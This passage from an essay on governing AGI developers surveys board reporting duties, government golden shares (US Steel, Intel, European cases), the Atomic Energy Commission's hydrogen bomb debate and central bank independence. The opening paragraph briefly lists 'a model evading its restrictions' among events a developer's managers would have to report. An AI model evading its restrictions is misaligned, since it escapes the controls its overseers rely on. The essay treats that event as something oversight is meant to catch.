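Managers should also be required to report certain events whether or not they consider them important. If Blue Bell had required its managers to tell the board about every positive listeria test, the directors would have heard about ten in 2014. Boeing now aims to tell its directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, if practicable, but someone still has to decide what is significant. An AGI developer could name the events in advance, such as a failed safety test, a model evading its restrictions, or an order to switch off monitoring. Hiding one would be grounds for dismissal. The list would have to be fairly short, or the board's staff would have to sort through the reports, because directors can miss a warning among hundreds.

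### When directors begin to manage

The usual objection is that directors who gather all their own information end up running the company. *Caremark* partly agreed, saying that the law cannot require directors to know every detail of a large organisation. Accountability is also a problem. If the board's engineers tell the company's engineers how to run a test and it goes wrong, the directors can hardly blame the chief executive, and they end up judging their own work. Managers might also leave difficult decisions to the board.

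A board could avoid most of this by modelling its technical staff on financial auditors, who can examine a company's records and question its staff but do not keep the books or decide what to spend. The board's technical staff could have the right to see anything and repeat any test, but no authority to give orders. Only the directors, acting together, could tell the chief executive to stop something.

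In practice, the board's staff would have some influence over experiments even before the board voted, because an engineer who heard they were worried about one might well stop it. The checks would also slow the company down, though a developer without rivals could wait for the staff to repeat a test without falling behind.

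## Golden shares and government-appointed directors

Directors who fully understand a danger may still decide to run the risk, and a government may not want to leave that decision to them. One way to limit their discretion is a golden share, which carries vetoes or appointment rights far beyond its economic value. Its holder, usually a government, can own almost none of a company and still block its sale.

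A typical golden share lets the government block the sale of the company or its main assets, a move abroad, the closure of important sites, and any change to the articles that contain the veto. Some also let the government appoint one or two directors. The table compares golden shares with other ways a government can influence a company.

| | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
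| Regulation | Order or forbid conduct by every company the law covers | Needs a law, and a court can usually review its use |
| Ordinary shares | Vote on directors and large transactions | Needs a large, expensive stake to win |
| Board seat | Hear plans early, and vote on whatever the board decides | One vote among several, and a duty to the company |
| Golden share | Refuse consent to the acts on a list, however others vote | Cannot order the company to do anything else |

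### The US Steel share

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025 on national security grounds. Donald Trump had also opposed the deal, but as president he allowed it that June, after the companies signed a national security agreement that included a golden share. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls this the US government's first golden share, though Congress had let presidents name directors of the satellite company Comsat in the 1960s.

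The share pays no dividends and the government cannot transfer it. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, the government can appoint and remove one independent director, and can block:

- cuts to the roughly $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest
- a change of US Steel's name or headquarters, or a move of its legal home abroad
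- the transfer of production or jobs out of the United States
- large purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions on closing or idling plants, and on trade, labour and foreign suppliers.

The golden share has no end date, but some of its protections expire. The veto on cutting base salaries, for example, runs through 2030, according to Newsio (2025).

US Steel's charter gives these veto powers to Trump by name. While he is president, the listed decisions need "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the vetoes (Associated Press, *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, 2025). The charter's wording does not support the White House's statement that the share belonged to whoever was president.

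In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. US Steel had seven directors that summer, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025), so Shapiro's vote alone gives him little power. The agreement also requires a committee of three independent directors to report to the government on whether the company is keeping its promises, which gives officials a source of information inside the company that most holders of a veto lack.

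### The threat over Granite City

The government threatened to use its golden share in US Steel within three months of getting it. In early September 2025 the company told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there in November but would keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, to say that he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). On 19 September the company announced that it would keep supplying the plant.

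*Tools of Statecraft* describes this as a veto, but the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The Associated Press's *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) reported that US Steel would not discuss what had happened. The company said it was complying with the agreement, while the steelworkers' union accused it of trying to "wiggle out". It is debatable whether a plant that pays its workers to do nothing is idle under the agreement, but nobody had to decide because Lutnick's call settled the matter.

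The Granite City plant may have been worth keeping. In March 2026 US Steel restarted a blast furnace there and hired about 400 people, citing customer demand (AIST's *U. S. Steel Resumes Operations on Granite City Works’ Blast Furnace B* (2026)). But demand could have changed since September, and the company also had good reason to please Washington, so the restart does not prove that Lutnick understood the steel market better than Burritt. The plant's protection ends in 2027, eight years before the other plants' does, so what US Steel does there afterwards will be a better test of how much the veto mattered.

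The union mainly feared that Nippon Steel would move work to non-union plants, which the golden share does not prevent if the plants are in the United States. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thought the share could still help the union in its 2026 contract talks by protecting jobs that the union would otherwise have to bargain over. He told Bloomberg Law that the share would be significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card" (Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026)).

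Courts would probably do little to control how a president obtained or used such a share. *Tools of Statecraft* explains that the law on foreign takeovers bars courts from reviewing the president's finding of a threat to national security. Courts can review the terms of an agreement, but the terms need only resolve a security concern that the executive branch defines. The full agreement is also secret. *Tools of Statecraft* still welcomes the share, because it lets a company argue its case when circumstances change, whereas older agreements simply prohibited certain actions. That flexibility is useful, but it also lets officials demand something unrelated in return for their consent.

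### Intel: a tenth of the shares and almost no say

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, at $20.47 a share. It paid $8.87 billion, most of it grant money due under an earlier agreement, according to Intel (2025). The government got no board seat and no special right to information. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board, "with limited exceptions", according to Intel's announcement of the deal.

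The US government's 10% stake in Intel makes the company's leadership harder to remove when the government backs the board. If every share votes, dissenting shareholders then need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to win a simple majority. Intel warned that the government's holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. The government's single share in US Steel, which pays nothing, therefore gives it more power to stop managers than its Intel stake, which is worth billions.

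Intel's deal contains one deterrent to selling its chip factories. The government received a warrant to buy another 5% of the company cheaply, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of the factories. Intel can still sell them, but the government could then use the warrant, which would dilute the other stockholders' holdings. An AGI developer's charter could use the same device to discourage a sale of the company's most capable model, though it might not deter a leader who cared more about the project than the share price.

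### British shares and European judges

Britain made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state companies and did not want all of them to come under foreign ownership. It still has a golden share in the defence company BAE Systems. The share limits foreign holdings to 15% and requires the chief executive to be British.

British ministers did not always use their vetoes. Jaguar's articles barred anyone from owning more than 15% of the carmaker until the end of 1990, but the government gave up this protection in October 1989 and Ford bought the company. When the oil company BP bid for Britoil, which was also protected by a golden share, ministers first resisted, then gave way in return for assurances about its business in Scotland. Both companies' independence depended more on what ministers wanted at the time than on the companies' articles.

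An older arrangement gave the veto to directors appointed by the government. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, BP's forerunner, to secure fuel for the navy. It could appoint two directors with the power to veto the board's decisions. The Treasury promised in a letter to use the veto only on matters such as foreign and military policy, and apparently never used it. The company could therefore keep making its own commercial decisions, but that freedom depended on the promise in the letter.

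The European Court of Justice has ruled against many golden shares because European Union law protects the free movement of capital, and investors may stay away from a company if a minister can interfere with it. A state can still justify a veto on grounds such as public security, but the veto must go no further than necessary. Investors must also know in advance when the state might use it and be able to challenge it in court.

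In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine but upheld Belgium's power to oppose the sale of gas pipelines and similar assets. France required ministerial approval for anyone who wanted more than a tenth of Elf-Aquitaine. The court accepted that France could protect its oil supply, but objected that investors could not know from the rules when the minister would refuse. The Belgian minister had 21 days to object, could do so only to protect energy supplies, had to give reasons, and could be overruled by a Belgian court.

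Britain lost a case at the European Court of Justice in 2003 over the airport operator BAA. It argued that BAA's 15% limit on any one holder's votes was an ordinary company rule, but the court found that the state had imposed it by using its public powers. In 2007 the court also ruled against a German law on Volkswagen that let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each name two members of the supervisory board as long as they held any shares. The judges objected that this gave both governments more influence than their investment would normally bring.

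In 2010, Portugal's government used its golden shares in Portugal Telecom to block the sale of the company's stake in the Brazilian mobile company Vivo to Spain's Telefónica, although nearly three-quarters of the votes favoured the sale. The European court ruled against the golden shares eight days later. Within a month Telefónica had raised its offer and the sale went ahead, so the veto gained Portugal a delay and a better price.

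A European government that wanted a veto over an AGI developer would be safest following the Belgian model, which limits the veto to a short list of decisions, sets a deadline for using it and requires written reasons. A defence justification might give the government more freedom, but these limits would still be worth having because they make it harder to use a safety veto for other purposes. The US Steel golden share is also limited to a list of decisions, but it gives the company no comparable protection against a refusal made for political reasons.

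### Small stakes in Chinese internet companies

Chinese state bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several internet companies. In 2021 an investor linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The social network Weibo had agreed to a similar deal in 2020, and a state fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

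According to press reports, ByteDance's charter gives the state's director a vote on strategy, investment and senior appointments, as well as influence over content. ByteDance has said the government's stake was needed for licences in China and does not affect TikTok, its app for other countries. Both accounts may be correct, since the stake is in a domestic company.

Little public evidence shows that these directors have changed company decisions. Their influence would be hard to detect because Chinese regulators can already order a company to delete content or withdraw an app without a director's help, as they did in 2021 when they had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores. Comparing how quickly companies obeyed such orders before and after selling the government a stake would help, but the orders and board minutes are usually not public. The most plausible advantage of a board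 seat is that officials hear about products at the planning stage, when they are easy to change.

### Whom does a government's director serve?

A government-appointed director normally owes the company the same duties as any other director, but a government that holds a veto can generally use it for its own purposes.

At US Steel, Shapiro is a director and Kimmitt holds the government's veto. Suppose the board discusses a plant that loses $200 million a year. Shapiro should ask whether closing it would be good for the company, and may have to vote to close it. Kimmitt can then refuse consent because the government wants the steel. This division is sensible because a director who also held the veto would find it much harder to keep the two roles apart.

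But Shapiro and Kimmitt both work for the Commerce Department, and Trump's letter lets them keep these roles only while they are government employees, unless he decides otherwise. A director who voted against the president's wishes could lose the seat. The company and the government should also agree in advance on what Shapiro may tell his colleagues in Washington about confidential board discussions, because managers who expect every remark to reach the government will say less to the board.

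A golden share requires a company to accept the government's veto over a listed set of decisions, but on everything else its directors still have to serve the company and its owners. *Tools of Statecraft* therefore seems to go too far in arguing that a golden share obliges the company to act loyally in the interest of the government as a stockholder. A government-appointed director does not acquire a duty to humanity by representing the public, so an AGI developer whose directors were supposed to serve humanity would need to say so in its charter.

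### Has any government got such a right in an AI developer?

As of early December 2026, no government was publicly known to hold a golden share in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX. China's stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries are the closest examples, since both groups build advanced AI models, but it is unclear whether the state's directors have any say over that work.

The United States has shown interest in owning part of the AI industry. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government already had shares, warrants or golden shares in roughly 20 companies. In July 2026 news emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put 5% into a public fund (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*).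 Trump had said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). The talks were still at a very early stage, and Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

An ordinary 5% stake would give the government little formal power at OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints the company's directors. It could also make the government less careful. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit a model's release would have a financial interest in the decision. The government can already delay a release without owning a stake, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 days before the news of the investment talks.

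Senator Bernie Sanders proposed going much further, with a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and have votes and seats on the boards, according to The Statesman's *Explained*. The fund still might not control Anthropic if it received only ordinary shares, because all the Class A stock together has less than half of the general vote and cannot elect the trust's directors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

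### What a veto can do against determined leaders

Golden shares work best on acts that outsiders can see and that take time to complete. A company cannot sell itself in secret, and closing a steel plant with 800 workers is hard to hide. At an AGI developer, a government could use a golden share to block a merger, a move abroad or the licensing of a model to another company. But a chief executive could skip a safety test or start a dangerous experiment without anyone's consent unless the charter listed those acts, and the government might not find out in time to intervene.

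The government could add large training runs and internal use of the most capable models to the list of decisions that require its consent under a golden share. But officials would then need engineers inside the company to tell them what was happening, and the officials would have to answer requests for consent quickly. With only one developer, this would be much like regulating an industry. The golden share might still be useful because the government could refuse consent without first passing a law, but for the same reason a court should be able to review the refusal.

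A safety veto should also let its holder block a release or the start of a project, but never a pause. Many of the US Steel rights exist to keep plants running. If a government copied the clause on closing or idling facilities into an AGI developer's charter, a president who feared falling behind another country could stop the board from pausing a dangerous project.

Any such right also passes to the next government unless the charter says otherwise, and a president may not need it to put pressure on a company. *지분 확보에 경영 개입까지...美서 '트럼프식 국가자본주의' 비판 확산* (정, 2026) reports that Trump has said openly that he played a part in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. It mentions American stakes in Intel, US Steel and the mining company MP Materials, but none in Nvidia.

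A golden share might help an independent board most by giving the government a veto over the board's removal. If Vermont had held a share in Ben & Jerry's with a veto over changes to the bylaws, Magnum could not have imposed its term limit without the state's consent. A similar share would have helped OpenAI's directors less in 2023, because they could have kept their seats without it and no veto could have made the employees stay.

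## The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

A government that wants more than a veto over a technology can own it outright and put a board in charge, as the United States did with atomic energy after the Second World War. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the laboratories, factories and materials that the Army had used to make the first atomic bombs. The AEC is the closest precedent for a civilian board governing a technological monopoly, although it had a monopoly only at home, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

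### What the law gave the commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president nominated five commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. After a short first term, they were to serve five-year terms, with one seat opening every year. The president could remove them only for cause. They could hold no other job, so they had far more time for the work than the part-time directors on OpenAI's safety committee.

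The commission owned all the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Nobody else in the country could build an atomic weapon without its permission.

The president appointed the commission's chief executive, the general manager. The commissioners could only recommend a dismissal until Congress later gave them the power to appoint and dismiss the general manager themselves. They also needed the president's express consent, obtained at least once a year, to make weapons. If they had refused to make a weapon, the president could have directed them to let the armed forces make it.

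Nine civilian scientists, also chosen by the president, sat on a General Advisory Committee. In 1949 its chair was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war. A Military Liaison Committee could appeal against the commission's decisions, and the president made the final decision. In Congress, nine senators and nine representatives formed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills to both chambers. The commission had to keep the Joint Committee fully informed, so the committee's members knew secrets that other members of Congress did not.

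### Lobbying for the hydrogen bomb

President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Commissioner Lewis Strauss wanted to answer it with a "quantum jump" in weapons. He meant the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The commission expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

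The other four commissioners were not yet persuaded, but Strauss went around them in less than two weeks. According to *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, he raised the matter over lunch on 5 October with Sidney Souers, the secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about such a weapon but wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly.

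Scientists at the commission's own laboratories did much the same. Edward Teller had worked on the hydrogen bomb for years at Los Alamos. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew in from Berkeley and met the commissioners on 10 October, but they also had lunch that day with Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, found their enthusiasm distasteful, while McMahon became the bomb's most determined supporter in Congress.

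### The advisers say no

The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October 1949. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of them would endorse a high-priority programme, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They objected that its power had no upper limit, so using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale, and they thought ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They recommended studying how to make more fissile material and intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

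The eight disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test if another country broke the pledge. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden, so the committee's famous unanimity includes only those who attended. He had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear good arguments before he could oppose the bomb.

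### Three commissioners against two

The commissioners gave Truman their views on 9 November in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). They explained that they normally decided whether to develop a new type of weapon after consulting the military, but that this one would be so destructive that they felt they had a duty to put the question to him.

Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the hydrogen bomb "at this time". Lilienthal argued that it would add nothing to the country's strength and would convince much of the world that America was resigned to war. Smyth, a physicist, doubted that it would give the US a military advantage, even if the Soviet Union had it too. He also noted that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The same argument favours pausing a dangerous AI project if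 its developer has no rivals.

Gordon Dean thought that renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and alarm Western Europe. He and Strauss proposed that the United States hold secret talks with Moscow on controlling weapons of mass destruction, and build the bomb if the talks failed and the military agreed. By 25 November, when he wrote his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss no longer asked for talks first. He wanted work to start at the highest priority, subject to the views of the Defense and State departments, because America "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy".

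Lilienthal submitted his resignation two days before the commission reported. Hewlett and Duncan describe him as tired and much less willing to fight, and Oppenheimer doubted that he could win the commission's support. A stronger chairman might have persuaded Dean, but the commission would still only have been advising Truman.

### Ten minutes at the White House

The bomb's supporters did not accept the commission's advice. In a letter to Truman of about 5,000 words, dated 21 November, McMahon attacked what he saw as a contradiction. He argued that if the bomb could do no more than existing weapons, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was in a class of its own, it would surely be decisive in war. But a bomb can be far more destructive without being much more useful if the enemy has few targets large enough. McMahon accepted that there might be only two or three such cities in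 Russia, though he also listed many military targets. Two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, wrote that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the bomb.

Truman had meanwhile referred the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. The commission, which had voted three to two, now had only one of the committee's three voices. Hewlett and Duncan report that Smyth and one of the advisers' staff complained that the military could see all the commission's technical work but gave the commission almost no military estimates in return. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the advisers' arguments. Truman considered it confidential advice to him, so Lilienthal could not show it to the advisers, and they never had a chance to answer it.

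On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman in his office. The meeting began at about 12.35 and ended before 12.45. Lilienthal started to explain his objections, but Truman interrupted. He said that a quiet examination would have been possible if a senator had not mentioned the bomb on television in November, and that there was now so much excitement that he had no choice but to go ahead.

Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said he had directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. At first he asked only for research into whether the bomb would work. Two days after the statement, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union, and on 10 March Truman approved preparations for production.

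The laboratories did as Truman asked. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said in February that some physicists had moral reservations and that he was finding it hard to set a timetable, but he already had a programme to present. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. Some of the advisers had wanted to resign when they heard of Truman's decision. A public protest was about the only power they had left, but Lilienthal urged them not to leave so quickly that it would look like one.

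### Failure or democratic control?

Hewlett and Duncan put much of the blame for the outcome on Lilienthal. They think he ruined the chance of an open discussion by treating the bomb so much as a moral issue, and that the commissioners and advisers who went beyond technical questions gave up their protection as experts and exposed themselves to political attack. They may be right about Washington, but this would be poor advice to a board. Physics could not settle whether the country should build a weapon without limits, and somebody had to tell Truman that it was also a moral question.

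Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the country's second weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers had been basically correct. The United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons in November 1952, which supports their claim that it could have retaliated without a hydrogen bomb. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it. If so, American restraint might have won some goodwill elsewhere but would not have prevented the arms race.

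The democratic case for leaving the decision to Truman is strong, whoever was right about the bomb. Voters had elected him and could remove his party, whereas none of the five commissioners had ever stood for election. The commission told him the decision was his. It also made sure he had the arguments against the bomb in writing before he decided, which an Army-run weapons programme might not have done.

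The way Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb is harder to defend. He took twelve weeks, so the commission's advisers needed a right to see and answer the case against them more than the commission needed a power to delay him. Secrecy also kept the public out of the argument until January, while people who favoured the bomb could lobby the few members of Congress who knew about it. If a government ran an AGI project, its board would probably be in a similar position on the largest questions. The law could at least require the president to hear the board's experts after they had read the opposing advice, and to publish as much of the disagreement as security allowed.

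Outside that one decision, the commission had considerable authority. It ran a huge industrial programme, and the American stockpile grew from fewer than 200 warheads in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Civilian control weakened over the same period. The commission at first held the finished bombs, but from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all of them, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

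### The vote against Oppenheimer

The commission changed more through appointments than through argument. Strauss, satisfied that the hydrogen bomb was under way, resigned on the day of Truman's decision and returned as chairman in 1953 under President Eisenhower. That November William Borden, the Joint Committee's former chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its charges cited his past links with Communists and also his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

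A three-man panel heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer pressed Oppenheimer on whether the advisers had opposed only a crash programme. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said of the statement he had signed, "No. It opposed the program." Dean, who had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the bomb, testified that he was a man of "complete integrity" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

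The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commissioners agreed, four to one. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, and denied that his views on the bomb had counted against him. Smyth dissented. He and Strauss, the only commissioners left from 1949, were again on opposite sides.

The security question was real, because Oppenheimer admitted lying to wartime investigators about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But his contract as a consultant was due to expire the day after the vote, so the commission could have let it lapse. Rabi told the panel that if you don't want to consult a consultant, "you don't consult him period". A public finding against such a prominent physicist was bound to make other advisers more careful about what they said. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided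 the decision because the process had been unfair.

An AGI developer would also have secrets, and whoever controlled access to them could silence an expert without answering the expert's arguments. A board that wanted frank advice could let an outside panel decide on its advisers' clearances. The panel's decisions would need to be final, whereas the AEC used a panel but kept the last vote for itself.

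### Promoting nuclear power and regulating it

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under licence from the commission. The same five commissioners now had to encourage a new industry and decide whether its plants were safe.

The conflict showed within two years. Several companies wanted to build an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June 1956 the commission's expert committee on reactor safety reported that there was too little evidence to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. The commission at first kept the report from the public, and in August it granted a construction permit, arguing that the companies could resolve the doubts before the reactor started. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, seven to two. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though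 nobody was hurt.

The commissioners had been better informed than the directors of Theranos, because their own experts had warned them in writing and in time. But refusing would have set back an industry that Congress had told them to develop, and McMahon's old committee, which was supposed to oversee them, was at least as keen on nuclear power as they were.

The commission tried to separate promoting nuclear power from regulating it internally. From 1961 its regulatory staff no longer reported to the general manager, but both still answered to the same commissioners. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was not taking its environmental duties seriously enough. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in commercial reactors would work.

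By then even supporters of nuclear power saw that a distrusted regulator was bad for the industry. The 1973 oil embargo gave Congress another reason to act, because President Nixon wanted one agency to research all kinds of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. A new five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had a single head, took over research and weapons development, including Los Alamos.

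Congress therefore kept a board to judge reactor safety, but no longer had one in charge of developing nuclear weapons. That division would suit an AGI project in one respect, since the people who approved a model would not also be responsible for finishing it on time. But the regulator would have to learn about the models from an organisation it did not run, so it would need a legal right to enter the laboratory.

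## Central bank boards

The atomic energy commissioners had fixed terms and protection from dismissal, but the president still made the final decision on the hydrogen bomb. Central banks can usually set interest rates without a politician's approval. Governments gave them this freedom because elected politicians are strongly tempted to cut rates, which soon brings more jobs, while the resulting inflation may not arrive until after an election.

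The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon set out the problem in 1983. In a simple version of their model, a government dislikes inflation but also wants output to be *k*% above the level the economy can sustain, and it gives output a weight of *λ*. Each percentage point of inflation that people did not expect raises output by *b*%. If people expect inflation of *πᵉ*, the government chooses actual inflation, *π*, to minimise

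*π*² + *λ*(*b*(*π* − *πᵉ*) − *k*)²

People can work out what the government will do, so they expect the inflation they get, which is *λbk*. If *λ* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *k* is 4, inflation is 2%, and output is no higher than it would be with zero inflation. An official who halved *λ*, the weight given to output, would halve inflation without lowering average output. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing officials who give output less weight to run central banks, though he noted that they would also do less to soften recessions.

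### Terms, budgets and instructions

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the European Central Bank (ECB) protect their decision-makers in similar ways.

| | Federal Reserve | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets interest rates | Seven governors and five of the 12 regional bank presidents | Six executive board members and the heads of the euro countries' central banks, who take turns to vote |
| Who appoints them | The US president nominates governors and the Senate confirms them; regional banks choose their own presidents, with the governors' approval | European leaders choose the executive board; each country chooses the head of its central bank |
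| Term | 14 years for governors, staggered | Eight years for the executive board, not renewable; at least five for national governors |
| Removal | The US president can remove governors, but only for cause | Only the EU's top court can remove executive board members, at the ECB's request; it can also overturn a country's removal of its governor |
| Budget | Sets its own, from its own income | Sets its own, from its own income |
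| Who can change its aims | Congress, by an ordinary law | The EU's member states, by a treaty change that all must ratify |

One Fed governor's term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can count on filling only two of the seven seats, although governors often leave early. The EU treaty bans the ECB's decision-makers from taking instructions from governments and bans governments from trying to influence them. That ban is hard to enforce on private phone calls, so the non-renewable term may do more good, because a government can't offer a second term in return for lower rates.

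These protections allow central bankers to resist pressure but do not ensure that they will. President Nixon's White House tapes record him pressing Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair and his former adviser, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. Although Burns had a long term and a budget that Congress did not control, the Fed kept policy loose. Inflation passed 12% in 1974, though the oil embargo and the end of price controls also contributed.

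### How central banks answer to the public

The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank have both published a 2% inflation target, so anyone can see when they miss it. Both had expected rising inflation to be temporary, but in 2022 it reached 9.1% in the United States and 10.6% in the euro area. The banks' leaders kept their jobs, but they had to explain themselves in public and then raised interest rates sharply.

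The Fed publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and names anyone who voted against the decision. The ECB publishes an account after four weeks, without names. The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year, and the ECB's president normally appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year.

Congress can also rewrite the Fed's instructions, as it did in 1977 when it told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The ECB is further from democratic control because a single EU country can block a change to its mandate. This protects the ECB well in a crisis but would make a mistake in the mandate very hard to correct.

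### Does independence lower inflation?

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It gave each of 16 legal features a mark from 0 to 1. Limits on lending to the government made up half of the total score, and rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made up a fifth. The rest came from the bank's objectives and its authority over policy.

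Industrial countries with higher scores for legal independence had lower inflation, but no such link appeared in developing countries, where governments often ignored the law. In developing countries, the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation. Countries that replaced their governors quickly tended to have higher inflation, and Argentina's governors lasted only about 13 months on average. High inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal, so it may cause some of the turnover.

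In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988, measuring independence by averaging two earlier indices. Germany and Switzerland scored highest, at 4, and had average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand scored 1 and had 7.6%, while Spain scored 1.5 and had 8.5%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, which fits the prediction that lower inflation need not reduce average output.

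The German public's hatred of inflation, often traced to the hyperinflation of 1923, could explain both Germany's independent central bank and its low inflation. Bernd Hayo (1998) used European opinion surveys to argue that people in low-inflation countries were more sensitive to rising prices. Adam Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, thought the financial industry mattered most. Once he accounted for how strongly banks opposed inflation and how much political influence they had, legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation rates.

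Britain offers a better test. On 6 May 1997, days after an election, the new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Bond prices soon implied that investors expected long-run inflation to be roughly half a percentage point lower. The British public can hardly have changed its mind about inflation in a few days, so the drop is hard to explain if independence has no effect, though investors may partly have been reacting to what the announcement revealed about the new government.

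Central bank independence therefore probably lowers inflation somewhat, but by less than comparisons between countries suggest. Even this smaller effect is only weak evidence for protecting directors from dismissal, because job security was a small part of what Cukierman and colleagues measured.

### Outvoting the chair

Central bank boards sometimes overrule their own leaders. On 24 February 1986, four Reagan appointees on the Fed's seven-member board outvoted the chair, Paul Volcker, to cut the rate at which the Fed lends to banks. Volcker threatened to resign, and by that afternoon the governors had reversed the vote. They made the cut two weeks later, alongside cuts by Germany and Japan. Like OpenAI's directors, the governors had enough votes to overrule their leader but were not prepared for him to leave.

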